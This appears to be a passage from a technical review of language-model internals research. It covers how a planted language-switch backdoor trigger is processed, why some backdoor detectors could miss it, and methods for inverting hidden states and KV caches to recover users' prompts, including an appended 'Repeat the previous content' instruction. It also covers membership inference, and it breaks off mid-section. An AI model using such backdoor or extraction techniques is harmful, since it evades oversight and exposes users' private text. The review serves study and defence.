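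Lasnier and colleagues copied hidden states from runs with a real trigger into runs with fake Latin triggers of the same length. In most cases, the trigger's effect appeared at its last token within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers. With the German trigger in the smallest model, however, the signal appeared at an earlier token and moved to the last one only around layer 12.

Kulumba and colleagues found that attention heads in layers 3 to 7 of the 32-layer, 8-billion-parameter model combine the French trigger's nine tokens into the hidden state of the last token. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%.

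The order of the tokens within each word mattered a great deal. Shuffling all nine tokens reduced the share of prompts that led the model to favour French from 98% with the real trigger to 12%. When the three words were rearranged but each was kept intact, the trigger still worked at least 96% of the time, except in fully reversed order, where it worked 69.8% of the time. The heads apparently assemble each word first and then combine the words in a way that depends little on their order.

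Kulumba and colleagues also trained a probe at each layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes identified ordinary French at every layer. For triggered prompts, they assigned French a probability near zero through most of the middle and later layers, rising to about 1 only at the last. Yet patching showed that the hidden states already carried the signal that would produce French.

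They suggest that the signal travels in a direction at right angles to the one that separates French from English. But they acknowledge that their sentence pairs give a consistent French-English direction only in layers 0 to 5, so the middle layers have no stable direction for the signal to be at right angles to. A simpler possibility is that the probe had learned to recognise the language of the text so far. A triggered prompt is mostly English text that is about to continue in French, so "English" would be the right answer for such a probe. A probe trained to predict the language of the next word might have found the signal.

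The route through these layers is also less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Replacing the last token's hidden state with a corrupted one removed nearly all of the preference for French at every layer tested. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the whole signal passes through that position. But the model always predicts the next word from the last token's final hidden state, and replacing the entire vector also removes everything else in it.

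Their link-blocking experiment suggests a second transfer. Zeroing the keys and values of the trigger tokens in only the last layers had no effect, but the effect grew as they extended the block back to layer 17. The last token apparently still draws on the trigger tokens there, well after layer 7. Patching that layer's attention output recovered 22% of the effect on average, though this varied widely between prompts. Patching the last layer's MLP recovered the most, 62%.

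**Trigger heads and language heads.** To find which heads carry the signal, Lasnier and colleagues used 1,000 English passages and their translations. In runs with a fake trigger, they replaced each head's output with its average output in runs with the real trigger. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the first token of a French or German continuation. They made a second ranking, without triggers, by comparing runs on French or German text with runs on English text. At most ten heads stood out in either ranking, mostly in the upper layers.

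They compared the two top-ten lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so three to six of the ten trigger heads were also ordinary language heads. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the lists shared five heads for French and six for German. Two random lists would have an expected index below 0.01.

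That comparison is a weak test. Heads rank higher on both lists if they make a French or German word more likely, so any head that generally helps to produce such words will tend to appear on both. A stricter test would have used the overlap with heads for an unrelated behaviour as the baseline.

Other results make a shared mechanism more plausible. Lasnier and colleagues took the most strongly shared head in each model and compared its average output after a trigger with its average output in ordinary text of the same language. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.37 and 0.80 in five of six cases. The similarity between French and German outputs was much closer to zero. Many of the same heads also handled Italian and Spanish, which had no triggers, so planting the triggers probably didn't create these heads.

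Ablating the shared heads made all three models worse at predicting German continuations, compared with ablating random heads. For French, it made almost no difference in the two larger models, so switching off the shared heads would probably not disable the French trigger. Lasnier and colleagues suspect that the large amount of French in the training data gave these models other ways to produce it, but they didn't test this.

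Lasnier and colleagues report clean patching results for the German trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model, while Kulumba and colleagues found theirs too noisy to interpret and dropped that trigger. The two groups used different corruptions and measures of success, so some of what either group attributes to the trigger may depend on the method.

Some backdoor detectors look for internal activity that differs from a model's normal activity. They could miss a trigger like this one because the heads it shares with ordinary French writing do much the same thing in both cases. A detector that looks for signs of French in the middle layers could also miss the trigger if the detector works like Kulumba and colleagues' probes.

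Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring heads with known functions, which might reveal, for example, that the French heads have become active in an English conversation. But this requires knowing in advance which behaviour to watch for. Neither paper tested a backdoor detector, so the blind spot is a prediction. That prediction is also based on a harmless language switch in one family of models, and a backdoor that inserts insecure code might work differently.

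### Can later tokens influence earlier ones?

Tracing in a decoder assumes that information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In standard transformers, a mask in every attention head enforces this. Hybrid models replace some attention layers with other kinds, such as state-space layers, which pass a running summary of the text from token to token and have no attention mask to inspect.

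Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, tested whether released models obey prefix invariance, the rule that a token cannot affect the outputs at earlier positions. They ran each model on two texts that differed only in the last token, used hooks to record every layer's output, and compared the results at all earlier positions. In a correct model the difference is exactly zero. If it isn't, the leak begins at the first layer with a difference.

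To check the test, they inserted eight kinds of fault at three depths in eight public models. The test identified the correct layer in all 192 cases, while inspecting the attention masks revealed none of the faults. These faults were strong, and with weaker ones the test sometimes identified a later layer. In a 96-case comparison, a simpler check that compared only the models' final outputs also detected every fault but couldn't locate any. A gradient-based method located all 96 but required more computation.

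All eight models passed without the inserted faults, but the test texts were only 48 tokens long. Some hybrid models process text in chunks and pass a summary from one chunk to the next, so a text shorter than one chunk never exercises that code. When Kim and colleagues used longer texts and added more models, they found real leaks in two:

| Model | Chunk size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zamba2-1.2B | 256 tokens | Changing token 400 altered outputs from position 256 onwards, by up to 0.011 |
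| Nemotron-H-8B | 128 tokens | No difference for texts of up to 128 tokens, but a difference of up to 0.74 at 192 tokens |

Both leaks came from the same few lines of code in Hugging Face's Transformers library. Each chunk should receive a weighted sum of the summaries from earlier chunks. The weights form a grid with a row for each receiving chunk and a column for each source. The faulty code added down the columns instead of across the rows, which let information from later chunks into earlier ones. No information leaked into the first chunk because it always starts from zeros.

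Kim and colleagues replaced the faulty lines with the version used for Mamba-2, a related model, and the difference fell to exactly zero in both cases. They reported the Zamba2 fault to the library's maintainers and submitted a fix. The fault affects the plain PyTorch code, which runs when the optional fused kernels for these models are missing. They couldn't install those kernels, so they don't know whether the faster code has the same fault.

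Three other models, from the Falcon-H1 family, loaded incorrectly and gave identical outputs for different inputs. No difference could appear, so at first they seemed to pass perfectly. Kim and colleagues noticed only because the test also missed all 24 faults they inserted in each model. Whatever the vulnerability, an auditor who reports that a model is clean needs a check like this to show that the tool would have found a problem in that copy of the model.

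Kim and colleagues treat the leaks as a problem of correctness and fair evaluation, not security. A model that can use upcoming tokens can predict them more easily, so its scores on existing text can look better than they should. The leaks stay within one input, so they don't expose one user's text to another. They could still mislead a security probe, because the hidden state of a token before an injected instruction might already contain information about the instruction.

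## Can hidden states be turned back into the text that produced them?

Researchers who probe a model usually supply the input themselves, so its hidden states reveal nothing private to them. But other people may receive hidden states computed from text they were not meant to read. If they can invert the hidden states, meaning recover the words from them, then sharing the states also discloses the text.

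### Who sees another person's hidden states?

In split inference, a phone or laptop runs the first few layers of a model and sends the hidden states to a server, which runs the rest. This spares the device most of the computation and lets the provider keep most of the weights secret. The raw text never leaves the device, but the server receives a hidden state for every token. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a server that follows the protocol but also tries to reconstruct the text.

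A developer may also have to share hidden states with safety auditors, because some detectors of false statements, jailbreaks and backdoors use them as input. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) consider an auditor who has permission to see the hidden states and secretly keeps a copy to invert later.

Prompts can also leak through the KV cache, where the software saves keys and values computed from the hidden states of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Some services share these caches between users to save time. *CachePrune* (2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this without seeing any internal values. The attacker sends a guess at part of someone else's prompt and checks whether the service reuses a saved cache, which would mean the guess was right. Keeping each user's cache separate prevents this but loses much of the speed gained by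 sharing.

An attacker who obtains the cache itself has more options. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) presents three: working backwards from the cache and the model's weights to the input, running candidate texts through a local copy of the model until the caches match, and appending an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content" so the model recites the text.

Finally, many search systems store a vector, called an embedding, for each document and compare these vectors to find documents with similar meanings. A company can send only the vectors to an outside database and keep the documents to itself. The database has only one vector per document, which is far less information than the split-inference server has.

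### Early attacks

In 2020, Song and Raghunathan turned sentence embeddings back into a bag of words, a list of the words without their order. Pan and colleagues found in the same year that embeddings from general-purpose language models captured sensitive information from the text. In 2023, Morris and colleagues published Vec2text, a method that reconstructed whole passages. It generates a candidate text, computes its embedding, and uses a trained model to correct the text so that its embedding moves closer to the target. It repeats this process several times.

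Wan, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Information Leakage from Embedding in Large Language Models*, attacked the hidden states of larger models. Their simpler method picks the vocabulary token whose embedding is most similar to each hidden state. It works best in early layers, before the model has added much to the original embedding. For later layers, they trained a second model to convert each hidden state back into an approximation of the original embedding, and looked up the nearest token.

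F1 scores an attack by combining precision (the share of recovered words that are correct) and recall (the share of the original words that the attack recovered). If an attack returns ten words for a twelve-word sentence and eight are correct, precision is 80%, recall is 67%, and F1 is 73 out of 100. At layer 30 of the 32-layer Llama2-7B, F1 was 26 for the simple lookup and 66 with the trained model.

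### Inverting the middle of a model

Dong and colleagues tested whether depth protects the text, as people had often assumed. They used six models from the Llama and Qwen2.5 families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and developed four attacks. Two of them require the model's weights:

- **Embedding Recovery** starts with made-up embeddings, runs them through the model's first layers, and measures how far the result is from the stolen hidden states. It adjusts the embeddings to reduce the distance, repeats this thousands of times, and then replaces each embedding with the nearest real token.
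- **Token Basis Selection** builds each embedding as a mixture of fixed vectors and adjusts the proportions. This keeps the adjustments stable in deeper layers, where those of the first attack become enormous.

The other two are for an attacker who sees hidden states but not weights. In the first, the attacker checks whether the target is a modified version of a public model, trains a copy to produce similar hidden states, and uses the copy to invert the target's hidden states. The second treats inversion as translation. The attacker sends the target many texts, collects the hidden states, and trains a T5 model, a type often used for translation, to turn them back into text.

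For short prompts, Dong and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B with 479 instructions of at most 63 tokens. They compared their weight-based attacks with two earlier ones that use only the model's output:

| What the attacker uses | Prompts recovered exactly | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output text | 16% | 76 |
| Output scores for each token | 25% | 75 |
| Layer 2, Embedding Recovery | 53% | 88 |
| Layer 8, Embedding Recovery | 6% | 88 |
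| Layer 8, Token Basis Selection | 48% | 83 |
| Layer 16, Token Basis Selection | 32% | 69 |
| Layer 24, Token Basis Selection | 27% | 75 |
| Layer 32, Token Basis Selection | 4% | 56 |

A server that runs everything after layer 2 can therefore read more than half of such prompts word for word. From layer 16 onwards, though, F1 was no better than an attacker could get from the output alone. The test prompts came from the dataset of those earlier attacks, which favours those attacks, but the comparison still shows that hidden states don't always add much to what an attacker could already guess.

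Hidden states add much more for long prompts. Dong and colleagues took the 25 longest prompts from each of four datasets and inverted them from layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. With the best settings, F1 was 98 and 97 for the two sets of medical and mental-health questions and 92 and 95 for the two sets of programming problems. The longest prompt, at 4,112 tokens, had an F1 of 87. The attack recovered none of the 100 prompts perfectly, but the errors often left the meaning clear, as when "boyfriend" replaced "friend". For a 384-token prompt, an attack on the output text produced only a single unrelated question.

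Results varied between models for reasons that remain unclear. The attack exactly recovered 64% of the longest prompts in one programming set from Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model. It also worked on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with an F1 of 88 on mental-health prompts, but took seven times as long and used ten times as much memory as on the 8-billion-parameter one.

Without the model's weights, an attack's success depended on having training text similar to the target text. Inversion through a copied model never exceeded an F1 of 44. The translation attack exactly recovered 61% of short prompts from the same dataset as its training texts, but only 13% and 0% of the longer prompts in two other datasets. After training on general instructions, it reconstructed mental-health questions fairly well but failed on programming problems. It sometimes left out whole sentences, and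 because the output was still fluent, a reader couldn't easily tell.

### Four defences

Dong and colleagues then tried to protect mental-health prompts from the translation attack at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. They measured what each defence cost with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets 25%:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Rounding the model's weights to 8 or 4 bits | Almost no effect on inversion |
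| Setting random entries of the hidden states to zero | With 70% or more set to zero, MMLU fell to near guessing, but the reconstructions still scored above 70 for similarity |
| Adding noise to the input embeddings | Moderate noise pushed MMLU below 40% and barely affected inversion; stronger noise stopped inversion but reduced MMLU to guessing |
| Clipping the hidden states and adding noise for differential privacy | With noise weak enough to preserve most of MMLU, the attack worked as well as before |

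Under differential privacy, changing the input can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. The setting that preserved most of the model's performance had an ε of 5,000, which allows almost any difference.

The similarity score overstates some of the leakage. It uses another embedding model to compare the meaning of two texts, and it stays high for poor reconstructions. In another of Dong and colleagues' tests, reconstructed programming prompts scored 75 for similarity but only 29 for F1. A similarity above 70 may therefore mean that the attacker learned little beyond the topic.

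Token Basis Selection, the attack that recovers the most exact text, produced nothing meaningful under differential privacy, even at the weakest noise tested. Dong and colleagues' results fit the claim that a little noise can hide the exact wording from some attacks while a trained attacker still gets the gist. This is narrower than their conclusion that noise can't protect privacy without ruining the model.

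Choosing the noise more carefully might protect the text better. Fan and colleagues found that layers differ in how much a small change in the hidden states disrupts a reconstruction. Their defence, PriPert, searches for changes that disrupt the reconstruction as much as possible while changing the server's output as little as possible. They report much better protection than with random noise and only a small loss in performance, but they tested it against their own attack. An attacker who knows about the defence could design a different attack.

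### Do different texts always give different hidden states?

No attack can recover information that a model has discarded. Transformers seem to discard a lot, because many of their operations can give the same output for different inputs. Layer normalisation, for example, rescales vectors, so it can give the same output for a vector and its double.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that whole prompts nevertheless keep distinct hidden states. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Let r(s; θ) be the final hidden state of the last token of prompt s in a model with weights θ. The theorem states that, with probability 1,

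s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for every pair of prompts that fit in the model's context window. The theorem has several conditions. The model must be a decoder with at least one attention head per layer and a finite vocabulary. Its initial weights must come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian. Training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every component must also be real-analytic, which means roughly that a power series describes it around each point. Common activation functions such as GELU meet this condition, but a function with a sharp corner doesn't.

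The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. For example, a toy model with one weight, θ, might give one prompt the hidden state θ² and another the hidden state θ. The squared distance is then (θ² − θ)², which is zero only when θ is 0 or 1. If θ is drawn from a continuous distribution between 0 and 2, the probability of drawing either value is zero.

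Nikolaou and colleagues need only one set of weights that separates the prompts to rule out a distance of zero for all weights. If the prompts differ before their last token, they construct an attention head that attends almost entirely to the first difference and copies information from that position. They then show that a gradient descent step can't collapse a region of weight space with volume onto one of the thin sets where the distance is zero. The result therefore holds both before and after training. It can fail if someone deliberately chooses weights that break it, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

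They also searched for collisions, meaning different prompts with the same last hidden state. They compared about 5 billion pairs, drawn from 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, the web and code, and found no collisions in any model. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025), which builds on the theorem, also found no exact collisions in Llama-3 and Qwen models, even when the hidden states were rounded to 8 bits.

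The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round, so its guarantee doesn't hold exactly on a real machine. A hidden state in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 entries, so at 16 bits each it can take at most 2^65,536 values. Choosing one of 128,000 tokens takes about 17 bits, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible hidden states, and some prompts must share a hidden state. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, so this hardly affects ordinary text.

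### From distinct hidden states to recovered text

An attacker may know that only one text matches a hidden state and still not know how to find that text. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) therefore counts a model as invertible only if someone can find an inversion function in practice.

Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, makes the search manageable by recovering one token at a time, from left to right. In "Anna lives in Leeds", the first hidden state depends only on "Anna". SIPIT tries tokens in that position until one produces the stolen hidden state, then keeps "Anna" fixed and looks for the second token. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10^102 possible 20-token prompts, but SIPIT tries at most 20 × 128,000 = 2.56 million tokens. It also uses gradients to try the most likely tokens first.

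In a test on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the hidden states of one layer of GPT-2 Small. Of these prompts, 90% were meaningful sentences and the rest were random tokens. SIPIT took 28 seconds per prompt on average, while trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. SIPIT also recovered fifty 10-token prompts perfectly from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, taking about two minutes per prompt for Mistral and nine for Llama.

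The theorem applies to the last token's hidden state, but these results come from SIPIT, which needs the hidden state of every token. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from only the last token's state to future work. An attack on a split-inference server's data is therefore well supported, but exact recovery from a single vector remains mostly theoretical.

In an independent test, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*) ran SIPIT on 100 web prompts of 10 tokens and again recovered all of them from GPT-2's last layer, at 0.65 seconds per token. Their own method adjusts an embedding freely and chooses a real token only at the end. The standard version recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly, at about 15 seconds per token. Checking up to 10,000 candidate tokens for each position raised this to 97.5%, at about 28 seconds per token.

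Most of the slower method's failures involved common function words, and it recovered content words almost perfectly. A failed reconstruction can therefore still reveal names and diagnoses. An attacker can also check the result without the original text, by running the recovered text through the model and comparing its hidden states with the stolen ones, at least if the stolen values are exact. When Słowikowski and Majewski did this, the mismatch was about ten billion times larger for prompts with an error than for correct ones.

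Fan and colleagues' attack, ActInv, recovers all tokens at once. They tested ten Qwen and Falcon models on general questions and on messages from patients to doctors, which averaged 112 tokens. Average precision was at least 95% and recall at least 92% for every model. They estimate that ActInv's computation grows with the square of the prompt's length and SIPIT's with the cube, but this assumes that SIPIT reprocesses the whole recovered text at every step. Saving the keys and values of the recovered tokens would remove most of the difference.

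Nikolaou and colleagues also proved that SIPIT still works if the noise in each hidden state is shorter than half the distance between the two closest candidates. If that distance is 0.2, the noise must be shorter than 0.1. Random noise with standard deviation σ in each of 4,096 entries has a length of about 64σ, so σ must be below about 0.0016.

That guarantee is conservative. If an attacker picks the nearest candidate, only the part of the noise that points from the right token towards a wrong one can cause a mistake. That part has a standard deviation of σ, so even with σ = 0.02, it would have to reach five standard deviations to confuse those two candidates. This may be why some attacks still work at noise levels where the formal guarantee no longer holds.

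*An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025) describes services that show the server all the hidden states in shuffled order, relying on the huge number of possible orders for privacy. If only the token order is shuffled, an attacker can recover the text without first working out the order. The first token's hidden state depends on no other token, so the attacker can run each vocabulary token through the model and look for a match among the shuffled states, then do the same for the second token with the first in place.

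*Hidden No More*, a later version of that work, reports near-perfect recovery from several models with public weights, despite shuffling and noise. In *Cascade*, the same researchers (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) propose splitting the tokens among several parties so that no party sees them all. They report that this scheme resists their attack and runs orders of magnitude faster than existing ones. Its protection would fail if the parties pooled their data.

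An attacker who has only one hidden-state vector, or part of one, usually has to train a model to decode it. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) tries to recover the meaning of a prompt from one hidden state of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The attack needs a decoder trained on 2.68 million pairs of prompts and hidden states, which anyone can generate because the model's weights are public. The attacker therefore does most of the work before stealing a hidden state and can reuse the decoder on every victim.

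An attacker can sometimes infer private information from a very small part of a model's internal state. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) examines a Granite model that keeps a running summary of the conversation. Using a random 0.149% of that summary, the attack identified a private condition in the conversation 69% of the time in one run and 83% in another, compared with 25% for guessing. With the strongest noise reported, accuracy fell to between 37% and 42%. This is attribute inference, which only requires choosing among a few known answers, so it can succeed even when reconstructing the text would be infeasible.

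Averaged vectors are harder to assess. The theorem doesn't cover an average over all tokens, and SIPIT can't invert one because it works token by token. Vec2text and similar attacks can still reconstruct text from such vectors, but they need training and the reconstruction is approximate.

### What sharing hidden states with an auditor gives away

We should assume that an auditor who has the model's weights and the hidden state of every token in users' conversations can read those conversations. Withholding the weights offers limited protection, because auditors usually run their own test prompts, which give them the pairs of texts and hidden states needed to train the translation attack. The attack could work well if the test prompts resemble what users write.

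Nikolaou and colleagues argue that anyone who stores or transmits hidden states should have the same data-protection duties as someone who handles the prompts. They contrast this with a 2024 opinion from Hamburg's data protection commissioner, which concerned training data, not user input, and said that a model's weights are not personal data. Their argument is strongest for complete sets of hidden states and weaker for a single vector, since nobody has shown that an attacker can reliably recover a long prompt from one. Still, the evidence from partial access is a good reason not to treat a single vector as anonymous.

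Developers can avoid much of this exposure. For many audits, the auditor can write the test prompts, so the hidden states contain no user text. If the audit must cover real conversations, the developer can run the auditor's probe on its own machines and return only the scores. The auditor must then trust that the developer ran the probe on the right model and conversations. Dong and colleagues recommend confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data isolated from the machine's operator. Such hardware could also run the probe without giving either side a copy of the hidden states.

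## Can internal activity reveal what a model was trained on?

Membership inference means deciding whether a document was in a model's training data. Attackers use it, but a publisher might also use it to check whether a developer trained a model on its books, and a researcher might use it to check whether test questions were in the training data.

Several groups report that a model's hidden states and attention patterns reveal whether it was trained on a given text far better than its output does. Their classifiers score highly, but most of the tests don't establish whether the classifier detected training or only a difference between two kinds of text.

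### Measuring a membership attack

An attack takes a text x and returns a guess b, which is 1 for "member" and 0 for "non-member". Its advantage is the difference between how often it flags members and how often it flags non-members:

Adv = |Pr(b = 1 | x in the training data) − Pr(b = 1 | x not in the training data)|

An attack that flags 70% of members and 30% of non-members has an advantage of 0.40, while one that flags everything has an advantage of zero.

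The advantage depends on the threshold, so most papers report the AUC instead. Some also report the share of members that an attack catches when it wrongly flags only 1% of non-members. This share matters more for an accusation. An attack that catches 40% of members and wrongly flags 20% of non-members does better than guessing, but a publisher couldn't use it to show that a developer had copied a particular book.

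### Why a model's output gives so little away

The simplest test uses perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log p over a text's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. If every token had a probability of 0.25, the perplexity would be 4. Training on a text lowers its perplexity, so a low value suggests that the text was in the training data. But a cliché has low perplexity whether or not the model trained on it, and a list of serial numbers can have high perplexity even if the model did train on it.

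Other tests try to correct for this. One compares the text with slightly altered copies, another compares its perplexity with how much a standard compression program can shrink it, and a third, Min-K%, uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. None of them helps much with pretraining data. *Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2025) tried five output-based tests on seven models, using texts from Wikipedia, the medical archive PubMed Central and the forum Hacker News, and every AUC was between 0.47 and 0.54.

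One reason is that a large model is trained on most documents only once or twice, among a trillion or more tokens, so a single document changes the weights very little. *LLaMA* (2023), which describes Meta's first models of that name, reports that training used most tokens once, except for those from Wikipedia and books, which it used about twice.

The other reason is that non-members overlap with members. In many of the collections that Makhija and colleagues used, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in an average non-member appear in the training data. For computer code from GitHub and a set of mathematics problems, the figure is above 73%. A model can therefore respond to a document as if it had been trained on it, even when it hadn't.

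Membership is easier to detect after fine-tuning on a small, specialised dataset. It may also be easier to detect for a whole collection of documents than for a single passage, because weak evidence from each document adds up.

### memTrace

Makhija and colleagues argue that output-based tests look only at the last step of a long calculation and may miss traces of training in the earlier ones. Their method, memTrace, runs a text through the model and computes several kinds of statistics:

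- **Layer transitions.** The distance that each token's hidden state moves from one layer to the next, and the cosine similarity between the two vectors. If a hidden state changes from (2, −1) to (2, 1), the distance is 2 and the similarity is 0.6.
- **Predictions.** The entropy of the next-token probabilities, the probability of the top token, and its lead over the second.
- **Attention.** The entropy, concentration and mean distance defined earlier, the share of very small weights, and the attention that tokens pay to themselves and to the previous token.
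- **Context.** How much each new token shifts the average hidden state of the text so far, and how similar the first and last tokens' hidden states are.

For the layer transitions, memTrace records the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum over all tokens, and the positions of the minimum and maximum. A random forest then learns to separate members from non-members. It combines the predictions of 100 to 400 decision trees, each of which classifies a text by applying a series of threshold tests to these statistics.

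The texts came from three benchmarks. MIMIR draws on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte collection used to train the Pythia and GPT-Neo models. For each source in the Pile, it takes 1,000 members from the training set and 1,000 non-members from the test set. WikiMIA compares old Wikipedia pages with recent ones, and BookMIA does the same with passages from books.

These are some of the AUCs, with perplexity for comparison:

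| Texts | Perplexity, Pythia-1B | memTrace, Pythia-70M | memTrace, Pythia-1B | memTrace, Pythia-6.9B | memTrace, GPT-Neo-2.7B | memTrace, LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (MIMIR) | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| PubMed Central (MIMIR) | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Hacker News (MIMIR) | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| GitHub (MIMIR) | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
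| WikiMIA | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| BookMIA | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The preprint reports an average AUC of 0.85, as does the version published at EACL, a computational linguistics conference (Makhija and colleagues, 2026). But the 42 scores in the preprint's main results average about 0.83.

When the random forest used one layer at a time, it did best with the middle layers. Members also showed larger swings in entropy from token to token. Makhija and colleagues suggest that the model becomes very confident at certain points in a text it was trained on. But entropy also swings in any text that mixes stock phrases with names and numbers, so these swings alone don't show that the model has memorised a text.

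They also tested the random forest on near-copies, in which BERT had replaced about 15% of the words. For Wikipedia and Pythia-1B, the classifier flagged only 14.6% of the near-copies made from members, although 91% of the near-copies it flagged did come from members. They take the low recall to mean that the classifier doesn't treat a text as a member just because it has the same meaning as one.

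Another possible explanation is that the word changes pushed both groups towards "non-member", which could happen if odd substitutions alter the statistics of any text. If the two groups were the same size, the figures above imply that the classifier flagged only about 1.4% of the altered non-members as members. A classifier with an AUC of 0.89 and a threshold that balances the two error rates would typically flag about a fifth of unaltered non-members.

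### Probes on averaged hidden states

An earlier attack, *LUMIA* (Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues, 2024), used simpler inputs. It averaged the hidden states across all tokens and trained a separate classifier on the average at each layer. The paper calls these classifiers linear probes, but they are small neural networks. It reports the AUC from the best-scoring layer, which inflates the result somewhat.

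With a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and the version of MIMIR that Makhija and colleagues used, LUMIA scored 0.77 for GitHub but only 0.57 to 0.60 for the six other sources. Both methods were also tested on GPT-Neo-2.7B, where LUMIA scored 0.58 for Wikipedia and 0.77 for GitHub, while memTrace scored 0.86 and 0.72. LUMIA's averaging discards the token-by-token changes that memTrace measures, which might explain why LUMIA scored so much lower on Wikipedia. Averaging would also discard some clues unrelated to training, such as a text's length.

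Scores depend heavily on how the benchmark filters its non-members. The version above removes a non-member only if more than 80% of its 13-word sequences also occur in the training data. A much stricter version removes it if more than 20% of its seven-word sequences do. On PubMed Central, switching to the stricter version raised LUMIA's score from 0.58 to 0.98 with the same Pythia model, but it also raised the score of a simple output-based test from 0.51 to 0.78. Both scores rose because the stricter filter selected non-members that looked less like the training data, not because the model was leaking more.

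Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues also tested models that process images and text. The best AUC for each dataset and model size ranged from about 0.55 to 0.99. They found no significant difference between member and non-member images on two measures of visual similarity, but these measures could easily miss differences in subject matter or question wording.

### An attack that uses only attention

*AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) uses attention patterns alone to infer whether a text was in a model's training data. Promptfoo's *Attention Exposes Membership*, an entry in a database of language model vulnerabilities, lists 14 models on which the researchers tested the attack, from the GPT-2, Pythia, GPT-NeoX, OPT and Llama 2 families.

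One set of features compares each head's attention pattern with that of the same-numbered head in the next layer. The features include the correlation between the two patterns, the size of their difference, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. They also include the movement of each row's centre of attention:

c(i) = Σ j × a(i, j), summed over j

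In the earlier example, the even spread over four tokens has its centre at 2.5, and the sharp focus on the first token has its centre at 1.06. If a head in one layer had the even spread and the head with the same number in the next layer had the sharp focus, the centre would have moved by 1.44 tokens. Head numbers are arbitrary, so the two heads needn't have related functions. A classifier can still use the comparison because the numbering stays the same for every text.

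The other features measure how attention changes when the attacker drops some tokens, replaces some, or puts unrelated text in front. Zaree and colleagues first predict that attention will shift more for members than for non-members, because the change turns a memorised text into an unfamiliar one, but they later describe members as more stable. The classifier learns the direction of the difference from labelled examples, so it works either way, but its success doesn't confirm either explanation.

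On 32-token passages from WikiMIA, the attack reached an AUC of 0.996 for a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and caught 87.9% of the passages in the training data at a 1% false-positive rate. On MIMIR, its AUC averaged 0.83 to 0.87 for three Pythia models when it combined all three kinds of alteration. The AUC ranged from about 0.7 for general web pages and Hacker News to 0.99 or more for GitHub and mathematics problems.

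Some of these texts were easy to separate without using attention. Perplexity alone scored 0.86 to 0.88 on GitHub, compared with 0.61 to 0.65 for the Pythia models in Makhija and colleagues' experiment. Zaree and colleagues probably used a more strictly filtered version of MIMIR, so comparing the two attacks' averages could be misleading.

They also tried Pythia models trained on data without duplicate documents, which should reduce memorisation. With its strongest features, the attack's AUC changed by at most 0.01, and they conclude that removing duplicates is a poor defence. But a classifier that recognised the texts themselves would give the same result, because the texts were the same for both sets of models.

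Zaree and colleagues also tested whether the attack could pick out memorised passages in text that GPT-2 wrote. They gave GPT-2 the first few words of 14,000 web passages and compared its continuations with the real ones. Among the 1,000 most similar and 1,000 least similar continuations, the attack's score correlated with similarity at 0.48, compared with 0.32 for the best older measure, though leaving out the middle cases tends to raise a correlation. One of their two examples is an alphabetical list of countries, which a model could have learned from thousands of pages, so a good match is weak evidence that any one page was in the training data.

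### Classifiers that never see the model

If members and non-members differ in some visible way, an attack can score well without detecting any effect of training. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested for this with "blind" classifiers, which see the text but never run the model. They beat the best published attack on all eight datasets they tried. Four of the comparisons were:

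| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members caught at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg books | Members caught at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
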